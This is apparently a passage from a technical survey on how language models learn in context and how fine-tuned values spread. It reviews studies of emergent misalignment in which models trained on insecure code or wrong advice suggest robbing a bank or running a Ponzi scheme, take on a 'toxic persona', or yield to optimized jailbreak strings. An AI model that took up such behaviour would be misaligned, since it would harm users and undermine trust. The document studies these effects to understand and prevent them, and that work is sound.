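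Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, prove that a five-layer transformer can compute a Gaussian kernel smoother exactly. The early layers calculate the squared distance from the new input to each example, and the last layer turns these distances into softmax weights and uses them to average the labels. The transformer's parameters stay the same whichever function the examples in the prompt illustrate.

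Their error bound shows how many examples such a learner might need. After training on enough tasks, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+m)) for functions that don't change too abruptly, where n is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the number of dimensions along which the inputs really vary. Halving the squared error takes 4 times as many examples if m is 2 and 64 times as many if m is 10. If moral cases vary in many relevant ways, a prompt of ordinary length can't cover them by smoothing alone.

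To check whether training produces such a smoother, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The high value for 4 examples means little, because so few points often correlate by chance. With 32 examples, the Gaussian kernel would account for slightly less than half of the variation in the scores. The scores therefore tend to fall with distance, but many local methods other than Gaussian smoothing would show this too. They also noted that one GPT-2 head's scores on five sentences formed a kernel-like curve. This is much weaker evidence, because they had sorted the scores from highest to lowest, which makes any list of numbers fall.

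### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

A rival account holds that a transformer fits a small model to the prompt's examples by gradient descent as it reads, without changing its own weights. Suppose the small model predicts w · x and starts at w = 0. One gradient step on the squared error with learning rate η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer without softmax can compute this sum, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. The result is again a sum of labels weighted by a kernel, here x · x′, but it is not divided by the total similarity.

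Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, show how close the gradient-descent and kernel-smoothing accounts are. They set all the query, key and value matrices to the identity. Depending on the function applied to pairs of inputs, one such layer either takes a gradient step or acts as a kernel smoother that needs no bandwidth. Networks built from similarly simplified layers performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer on linear regression, small neural networks and decision trees. However, these tasks have numerical inputs whose distances are already informative, while language requires a learned similarity.

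One gradient step can give a very different result from full regression. Suppose a prompt includes an honest, polite answer with a score of 1 and a dishonest, polite answer with a score of 0. After one step from zero, honesty and politeness have equal weights, because the second example's score of 0 means it contributes nothing. Full regression puts all the weight on honesty. A transformer would need more steps, and so probably more layers, to get that result.

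*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer can run such an algorithm only with particular weights, so theorists must also explain why training would find them. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite several proofs that training does find them for a single layer of attention without softmax, trained on linear regression. Han and colleagues object that the transformers in this work are mostly trained on synthetic regression prompts, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text.

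### Bayesian inference over tasks

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model makes without specifying how it computes them. Pretraining covers many tasks. The model's best prediction for a new prompt is an average of the tasks' predictions, with each task weighted by how common it was in pretraining and how well it fits the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortized inference, because the network learns the inference rule once, during pretraining, and reuses it for every prompt.

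In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks came within 0.01 of the ideal Bayesian predictor's error. Evidence about natural language is weaker. The Bayesian account goes back to a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues, whose assumption about hidden Markov models Han and colleagues later borrowed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that their result doesn't show that models do Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts.

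The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts largely agree on the most studied task, linear regression with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise. The Bayesian prediction for this task is exactly ridge regression on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent approaches nearly the same answer, and a single step with the right learning rate comes close if there are many examples spread evenly in all directions.

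Another test distinguishes between the accounts. Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the language model Claude the triples (1, 2, 5), (2, 3, 8) and (3, 4, 11), followed by 5, 6 and a blank. The rule is that the third number equals the first plus twice the second, and Claude correctly answered 17. A smoother could have answered at most 11, because it can't go beyond the range of its labels. Regression, by gradient descent or otherwise, can find the rule, and so can a Bayesian learner trained on similar tasks.

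The results with random labels favour the Bayesian account, because the format and subject of the examples can identify a familiar task even if the labels are wrong. But a strictly Bayesian learner's current prediction must also equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example drawn from its own predictions. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues which found that language models violate this condition. The sensitivity to order is a problem for all three accounts in their simplest forms.

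### Priors implied by language models' predictions

Akata and colleagues measured which kernel best describes a language model's predictions from a prompt. They drew functions from Gaussian processes with known kernels, listed up to 49 noisy input–output pairs, and asked Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for the output at a new input. As the number of pairs grew, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression. These errors were also well below the expected error from copying the nearest example's output. A smoother with a well-chosen bandwidth could also beat that rule, so the result doesn't distinguish smoothing from ridge regression.

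The researchers then calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. With one input dimension, the best match was the Matérn-½ kernel, exp(−distance/ℓ), which describes jagged functions. The Gaussian kernel, which describes very smooth functions, was the worst match. With three or four input dimensions, the Gaussian kernel matched best.

The one-dimensional result is partly an artefact, because rough kernels leave more uncertainty between examples and so assign fairly high probability to a wide range of predictions. Even predictions from a Gaussian-kernel process scored higher under the Matérn-½ kernel than under the Gaussian kernel itself. After a correction for this, smoother kernels matched the models better in some cases, but short length scales ℓ still matched better than long ones.

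The length scale ℓ determines how far an example's influence reaches. For both kernels as Akata and colleagues define them, after a single noise-free example, the prediction for an input two units away is 78% of the example's label if ℓ is 8, but only 14% if ℓ is 1. If models treated verdicts in a prompt the way they treat these functions, each verdict would influence only closely related cases. But the experiments used abstract numbers, so they don't show what counts as close for situations described in words.

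Fine-tuning changed these implied priors. Akata and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, and its predictions became more probable under smooth kernels. Supervised fine-tuning tended to worsen the fit of its predictions for rough functions, but reinforcement learning improved the fit for both smooth and rough functions. So training can change how a model generalizes from a prompt as well as how it behaves without one.

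### Generalizing first and memorizing later

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) connect in-context learning with kernel regression on training data. Their learner is a kernel machine with fixed features and no attention. It treats a whole prompt as one input and compares it with the prompts it was trained on. Each prompt contains L examples of a linear task y = β · x + noise, where the vector β defines the task, followed by a new x for which the learner must predict y. The training prompts all come from a fixed pool of T tasks, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Turnbull and Simon test whether the learner can predict y when β is outside this pool.

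There are two ideal solutions. The generalizing solution is ridge regression on the prompt's examples, which is best for tasks drawn afresh from the Gaussian distribution. The memorizing solution is best for the training pool, and estimates β as

Σₜ wₜβₜ / Σₜ wₜ, with wₜ = exp(−Eₜ/2ε²)

where Eₜ is the total squared error of training task t on the prompt's examples and ε² is the noise variance. This is also a kernel smoother, but it averages over training tasks instead of over the examples in the prompt. It can never leave the range of tasks it was trained on. Since training rewards the memorizing solution, it is puzzling that models ever generalize to new tasks.

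A pool of two tasks shows how this can happen. Suppose x is the amount of risk in an action and y is the approval it receives. In half of the training prompts approval rises with risk (β = +1), and in the other half it falls (β = −1). The memorizing estimate is then tanh(S), where S = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ/ε². For small S,

tanh(S) ≈ S − S³/3

The first term is proportional to Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, which is what one gradient step computes, and it works for any β. The later terms pull the estimate toward +1 or −1. Suppose a prompt comes from someone with a milder attitude, β = 0.5, and has four examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5. If ε² is 0.5, the generalizing solution gives an estimate of 0.44, while the memorizing solution gives 0.999, which would mean this person holds the attitude at full strength.

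Turnbull and Simon show that, because of their spectral bias, kernel machines learn the memorizing solution term by term, starting with the simplest. The learner first predicts from the average training task. It then learns the gradient-step term, which recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of a new task, where L is the number of examples and d is the number of coordinates in x. The fraction is 54% with 7 examples and 5 coordinates, and 96% with 96 examples and 3 coordinates. The learner generalizes at this stage because it has only partly learned to memorize. With more data, it learns the higher terms and its predictions on new tasks get worse.

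Exact kernel regression on up to 50,000 prompts matched the predicted learning curves. Memorization takes far more data, so Turnbull and Simon also trained a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer on 8 training tasks. Its error on new tasks fell as the number of prompts grew from about 100,000 to 1 million, and began to rise again after about 10 million.

The higher terms depend on statistics of the task pool beyond its mean and covariance, such as skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). A finite random sample from a Gaussian distribution has this higher-order structure even though the distribution itself does not, and a large sample is closer to Gaussian than a small one. This may explain why Raventós and colleagues found that transformers generalize when they train on many tasks and memorize when they train on few. As evidence for this, Turnbull and Simon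 chose just four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Their fixed-feature network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and showed no memorization after a billion prompts.

They then tested the idea on 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers, which can learn features. Each model trained for 300,000 steps on one of three pools of 256 tasks, all with the same mean and covariance. One pool was an ordinary random sample. The other two were symmetric, so they had no skewness, and their kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its original size in one and almost zero in the other. All the models first approached the generalizing solution. The model trained on the ordinary pool began to memorize first, followed by the one trained on the 30% pool. The model trained on the pool with almost no kurtosis was still generalizing when training ended, though the theory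 predicts that it would eventually memorize too. Comparing the two symmetric pools isolates the effect of kurtosis better, because the ordinary pool also differed in skewness.

The results show that a model can learn in context without feature learning, although Turnbull and Simon agree that feature learning makes this more efficient. Their theory covers only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs, and they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to later work. If something similar happens in language models, a model trained on a limited set of value systems might follow an unfamiliar one described in a prompt early in training, but later replace it with the nearest one from its training data. The number of value systems in the training data would then matter less than how evenly they covered the possibilities.

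### Examples and written principles

A developer or user can express values in a prompt as cases with verdicts or as a written principle. The cases fit the kernel account directly, since each case is an input xᵢ and its verdict is a label yᵢ. If the model acts as a kernel smoother, repeated cases can outweigh a single exception.

A principle such as "never reveal a patient's records" has no place in this formula because it isn't a labeled case that the model could average with the others. A developer could replace it with a list of judged cases, but the result would depend on which cases were listed and how the model measured similarity. Attention layers also process the words of a principle, which may change how later layers represent each case. That would amount to changing the kernel, which the smoothing account treats as fixed.

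Principles fit more naturally into the Bayesian account, because any text can be evidence about the task. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a strict and a lenient attitude to privacy, and a principle is 20 times as probable in texts with the strict attitude. The principle alone moves the odds to 20 to 1 in favor of the strict attitude. If each lenient example then halves those odds, the lenient attitude becomes more likely after five examples. On this account, a principle and a few well-chosen examples can substitute for each other.

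Evidence about harmful examples also suggests that models do more than average labels. A prompt containing harmful answers on a narrow subject can lead some models to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in susceptible models this happens when the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. A smoother with a fixed similarity function would give the same result under either framing if the examples and labels were the same. The difference makes more sense if the model uses the framing to infer what it is supposed to do.

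### Generalization from context and from fine-tuning

A language model can generalize differently from the same information depending on whether that information appears in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared the two in Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, using invented facts so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers.

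In one test, the training data gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and the model then had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost always right when the data were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after it was fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names that had appeared as answers in training, regardless of the description. This resembles the spillover between contexts that Tomihari derived from the kernel.

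Context gave a smaller advantage for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as reading that "femp" are more dangerous than "glon" and inferring that "glon" are less dangerous than "femp". The advantage was large for simple syllogisms, which require combining two statements and so go beyond averaging labels. Context helped very little with inferring a category's other properties when the data stated only which broader category it belonged to.

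*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such advantage for in-context learning when models learned artificial languages defined by formal rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same distribution as the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings from a different distribution. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of tokens in the language, even when the rules were the same. So neither method generalizes better on every kind of task.

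These experiments tested facts and formal rules, not values, but values also have logical consequences that a model may fail to draw. For example, a model fine-tuned on the statement that safety rules override a user's instructions might answer wrongly when asked what can override a user's instructions, even if it would answer correctly with the statement in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues combined the two methods. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model improved greatly and in many cases did better than the model with the original data in its prompt. A developer could likewise have a model work out what a written principle implies in many different situations, then train on the results. This would provide the varied cases that a learner with a fixed kernel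 needs to generalize a value.

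## How far trained values spread in language models: the measurements

If fine-tuning amounts to kernel regression, it should change a model's answer to a new prompt more when the prompt is more similar to the training data. Several groups have tested this by training a language model on one value, or on one narrow kind of bad conduct, and measuring how it behaves on other subjects.

### What a fixed kernel predicts

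The correction that fine-tuning makes at a prompt x is a weighted sum of similarities, Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Suppose training pushes behaviour the same way in all n training cases and each case gets about the same coefficient α. If the kernel is the inner product of feature vectors φ, the correction is

α Σᵢ φ(x) · φ(xᵢ) = αn φ(x) · φ̄

where φ̄ is the centroid, the average feature vector of the training cases. One number for each prompt, its similarity to the centroid, then predicts how much the answer will change.

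The NTK's feature vectors are gradients, which take a lot of computing power and storage in a large model. Most studies therefore use activations, the vectors that pass between layers. Activations make up part of the NTK. Suppose a weight matrix receives the activation h for one input and h′ for another, and δ and δ′ measure how the outputs respond to changes in what the matrix produces. For a single token position, the matrix contributes

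(h · h′)(δ · δ′)

to the kernel. Activation similarity is only the first factor, so a study that relies on it can overrate two prompts that look alike inside the network but whose answers depend on different things.

A broad effect alone is not evidence against a fixed kernel, because even a baseline similarity of 0.05 between all situations can carry most of a trained shift to unrelated ones. The test is whether the size of the effect varies across prompts according to their similarity to the training data, as measured before fine-tuning.

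### Transfer between nine constraints

Liu (2026), in *May Research Note*, measured how training on one value affects others. The study took nine prohibitions from OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution and Google's Sparrow rules, including bans on white lies, stereotypes and affirming users' delusions. For each constraint, Liu generated prompts in which it conflicted with another value, such as user autonomy. Liu then used DPO to train a separate copy of Olmo-2-7B, a small open model, to prefer answers that followed that constraint, and tested every copy on all nine. The transfer from constraint i to constraint j is

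M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j))

where a(i, j) is how often the copy trained on i follows j, and a(∅, j) is how often the original model does. If the original follows a constraint 40% of the time and the trained copy 70%, the transfer is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

To predict these numbers, Liu had the model answer prompts for and against each value and used the average difference in activations as that value's vector. Across the 72 pairs of different constraints, the cosine similarity between the two vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with transfer. Embeddings of the constraints' written descriptions predicted transfer less well.

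The matrix is noisy, so no method could predict it perfectly. Matrices from different train-test splits correlated at about 0.8. A more realistic ceiling is about 0.63, the correlation Liu found by training a different model on the same constraints. The other model's results account for about 40% of the variation in transfer ranks, and the value vectors for about 10%.

Cosine similarity also gives the same prediction in both directions, so it can't predict that training against white lies reduces stereotyping more than training against stereotypes reduces white lies. The 72 pairs therefore have only 36 different predictions, all calculated from nine vectors, which makes the correlation less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

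*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a report from a research training programme, tries a harder version of the task. It uses only the training data and the model before training to predict how the model's ranking of 265 values will change. For preference data, the method averages the difference in activations between chosen and rejected answers, then measures how far this average points along each value's vector. The predictions mostly correlated positively with the actual changes, but the report calls its results "somewhat inconclusive".

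Many values rise and fall together with a model's readiness to refuse requests, so a method that predicted only whether refusals would increase could get much of the ranking right. This makes it hard to tell whether a method has found anything specific about honesty or compassion. The link persisted when the researchers rewrote the test to avoid questions that lead to refusals, as it would if a large shared feature were behind it.

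Activations did predict value changes better than text embeddings when the training data was narrow. When the researchers trained a model on buggy code, some safety-related values fell. Text embeddings could not predict this from the ordinary-looking programming prompts, but predictions from activations correlated moderately with the measured changes. In another case, a model became less safe after preference training, although the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The report's explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than the model's own. In the kernel formula, the correction also depends on the gap between the target and the starting output, so training on good examples can worsen a model whose own answers were already better.

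### Emergent misalignment and distance from the training data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in fields from health to mathematics. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

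Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization and depends on distance. From real chatbot conversations, they chose 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they calculated each prompt's distance from the centroid of the training prompts, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations. They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers for harm from 0 to 100.

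The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training and not from the prompts alone.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a particular prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of at most 20 and correlated the bins' average scores with distance. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation is linear and the remaining variation is independent noise, a correlation of only −0.23 across individual prompts becomes −0.72 across bins of 20. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation from prompt to prompt. However, some of that variation is scoring noise, because GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation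 of only 0.60 with human scores.

Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which makes the average somewhat too high, but they found the same pattern across many layers. A more serious problem is that prompts close to the three advice datasets also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem, and its correlations were also strong.

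The results also depend on the distance measure. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when straight-line distance was used instead of cosine, because the lengths of the activation vectors dominated the distances. A kernel account has to specify the similarity measure in advance, but so far researchers have chosen it partly by what works.

Changing the format of the training data provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. They also reformatted a dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%. The test questions are ordinary chat, so we would expect this if the kernel is sensitive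 to format. A value taught only through code reviews may therefore have much less effect in conversation than the same value taught through chat.

Distance from the centroid hardly predicts which small changes of wording will make a model's answers more harmful. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight standard test questions, leaving the content the same. The average harm scores for versions of the same question still had a spread of 50 to 75 points. Correlations between distance and harm were between −0.12 and −0.06 for these versions, and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases.

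Li and colleagues also fitted a direction to the harm scores of the 822 prompts, and it did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. This is compatible with kernel regression, in which the centroid is the right summary only if all training cases have equal coefficients. But fitting the direction requires harm scores from the misaligned model, so a developer couldn't use it to forecast the result of a training run.

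### The persona and direction accounts

The main rival explanation is that a model learns representations of harmful characters during pretraining, and that bad examples of almost any kind strengthen them. Wang and colleagues looked for these representations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

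The most powerful feature, a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. These interventions show that the feature can cause the behaviour, which a correlation with distance cannot establish.

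When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it too became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the training brought out something already present in the model, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. The written reasoning of some models trained this way included references to taking on other characters, including a "bad boy" persona.

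In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Soligo and colleagues made a related argument in 2025. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. The resulting directions were very similar for models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues, who dispute the argument, repeated the measurement with a wider range of data.

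| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

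The directions agree when the datasets share a conversational format, but not otherwise. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

The insecure-code direction may overlap with something that suppresses misalignment, since that increase would be strange if the two directions were merely unrelated. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found such features, many of them related to answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening them reduced misalignment, but weakening many of them did little to cause it. A description with only one harmful direction omits these features.

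The disagreement between the accounts is smaller than it looks. A kernel learner also changes an output along a single direction, because

Σᵢ αᵢ φ(x) · φ(xᵢ) = φ(x) · w, with w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)

In the kernel account, w is built from the training cases, so different data give different directions, whereas in the persona account the direction exists before fine-tuning and many datasets push the model along it. Both accounts can be true. If pretraining leaves a strong feature for harmful characters, and most prompts share that feature, bad examples on any subject will give w a large component along it, plus other components specific to the subject and format. Two models could then share the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found and still have quite different overall directions, as in the table.

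Soligo and colleagues later found that becoming generally harmful is a more stable solution for a model than giving bad advice in only one field, and that it reaches a lower training loss. Ridgeless regression similarly tends to change a shared feature when the training cases are varied.

Li and colleagues' direct test against personas is weaker than their test of directions. They instructed four models to act evil, or showed them eight harmful answers in the prompt, without any training. Harm then had little consistent relation to distance from the insecure-code data. The average correlation was −0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the examples, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlations varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The test is also weak because an instruction to be evil may call up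 a persona in all situations, while fine-tuning strengthens it most in situations like the training data.

Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment is easy to reverse. After a model was trained on insecure code, 200 benign examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment, and benign data unrelated to alignment could also suppress it. Either a shared persona feature or a fixed kernel with a large shared component would explain this. We can't tell from either result whether less visible effects of the harmful training remain.

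### Overlap in activations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied both the test prompts and their overlap with the training data. They first used the original model's activations on each test prompt to predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on it. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores without using the training data, so part of what looks like generalization could occur because some prompts are more likely than others to elicit harmful answers.

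Zhang and colleagues then examined how fine-tuning changed the activations. For each test prompt, they measured how much of its original activation lay in the 128 main directions of variation among the training prompts, and how closely its change in activation could be rebuilt from the changes at the training prompts. In layer 32 of a 64-layer model, the first measure explained 84% of the variation in the second, compared with 3% when they used random directions instead. In the last layer, the first measure explained only 26%.

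This is good evidence that prompts with overlapping representations move in similar directions during fine-tuning, as a kernel would predict. But the link is strongest halfway through the network and much weaker just before the output, where it matters most for the text the model generates. The measure also compares only the directions of the changes, not their sizes. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained with LoRA.

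Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, hoping to find a run that fitted the bad advice equally well but made the model less harmful elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference. The kernel account predicts this, because with a fixed kernel the fully trained model doesn't depend on the schedule. But a strong preference for a general persona would give the same result.

### Influence functions and gradients

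Influence functions estimate how much a training example contributed to a given behaviour. Let B measure the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a set of harmful answers, and let ℓₘ be the loss on training example m. The influence of giving that example slightly more weight is

−∇B · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ

where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction.

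The gradient of the loss on example m is ℓₘ′∇f(xₘ), where ℓₘ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If we leave out H, the influence is therefore −ℓₘ′ ∇B · ∇f(xₘ), which is the empirical NTK multiplied by the example's remaining error, as in the rate equation for gradient descent.

Including H accounts for similarities among the training examples. Suppose nine examples have the gradient (1, 0), a tenth has (0, 1), and the behaviour has (1, 1). With squared error and a penalty of ½‖θ‖², H is diagonal with entries 10 and 2. If all ten examples have the same remaining error, plain gradient similarity gives them equal influence. With H, influence is proportional to 1/10 for each of the nine matching examples and 1/2 for the tenth. Kernel ridge regression discounts near-duplicates in the same way.

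In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used these scores to estimate which examples cause emergent misalignment, then checked the results by retraining. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Plain cosine similarity between gradients worked nearly as well as the version that uses H to correct for near-duplicates.

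Training on only the least influential examples also produced a misaligned model, yet removing them from the full dataset made misalignment worse. Kernel regression allows the same data to have opposite effects alone and alongside other data. In the example with three judgments, approval at 0 lowered the prediction at 2, although on its own it would have raised that prediction.

It is still unclear what makes an example influential. The most influential advice tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but choosing data by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. Influence scores also depended on the model. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Scores from another model could still guide the filtering,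 but less effectively. If each model has its own kernel, a dataset that is safe to use with one model may spread harm in another.

*Concept Influence* (2026) applied the same retraining check to two traits, evil and sycophancy, and also found that examples in the same category could cause different amounts of misalignment.

Paulo and colleagues took their gradients from models that had already become misaligned. This is reasonable for finding the cause of a known problem, but the fixed-kernel account's predictions depend on the gradients before fine-tuning. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured gradients both before and after fine-tuning. They used the 6,000 examples of insecure code from the original experiment and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. For each example, they calculated how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers to non-programming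 questions. The table shows how often a random insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

This measurement comes the closest so far to testing the NTK itself, and the result is evidence against a fixed kernel. For Mistral, the starting gradients pointed slightly the wrong way, with secure code closer than insecure code to the harmful answers. For Qwen, they pointed the right way, but only weakly. A weak tendency could still matter because training adds up the effects of 6,000 examples, but that can't correct the prediction for Mistral, where the tendency is in the wrong direction.

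The strong similarity after fine-tuning is consistent with a kernel that adapts. Insecure code and harmful answers may have become more similar as the model learned to produce both, as in the two-layer linear network. The similarity would then be partly a result of the generalization and not an explanation of it.

Reddy and colleagues' method simplifies the NTK by using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, so the full starting kernel might do better. Starting gradients were also useful for a different question in the same study. The researchers took gradients from a small Qwen model they hadn't fine-tuned, ranked 939,343 ordinary training examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. Attacks using optimized text strings succeeded 37% of the time against a larger Qwen model trained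 on the rest, compared with 47.7% after training on the full collection. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general malice is less direct and so depends more on the particular model and its stage of training.

### How steady the measurements are

How misaligned a model appears in these studies depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that most work uses a small set of questions, one judge and fixed thresholds, and that changing any of these can shift the rate. Their benchmark, EMERGE, tests eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. It measures the change from the original model as a fraction of how much worse that model could have become, much as Liu's transfer score does for improvement.

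Fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets produced average shifts ranging from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost competence.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to which weights LoRA trained. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA left the corresponding parts of the other 48 unchanged. Only the parameters that training adjusts contribute to the NTK, so the choice of which weights to train affects which situations count as similar.

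The standard set of eight questions measured the overall size of the shift fairly well but did not show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Large differences were most common in deception.

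This weakens any conclusion drawn from a single harm score, including the correlation with distance. Distance might predict dangerous advice well and deception badly, and an average would hide the difference. EMERGE also has limits. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their uncertainty estimates don't include variation between training runs.

### How far alignment midtraining carries

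Emergent misalignment involves small, narrow datasets. OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining tested a much larger intervention and tried to spread good conduct as well as bad. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 fictional documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training that could mask the effect.

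The gap between the copies was widest on questions close to the documents, smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, and inconsistent in the chat and agent tests. A kernel with little shared similarity would produce this decline with distance.

Distance also doesn't explain why, in the chat results, both midtrained copies did at least as well as the copy that skipped midtraining, and much better on two tests. With a fixed kernel, opposite targets on the same inputs produce opposite corrections, so if stories about good AI systems improve behaviour, matching stories about bad ones should make it worse. The improvement must have come from something the two sets of documents had in common. OpenAI suggests that both made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whichever action the AI in the story chose.

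The effect of the misaligned documents tended to disappear during later reasoning training. Scores on most of the chat tests also rose as reinforcement learning continued, even though it covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, not conduct.

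## What the kernel view supports in arguments about alignment

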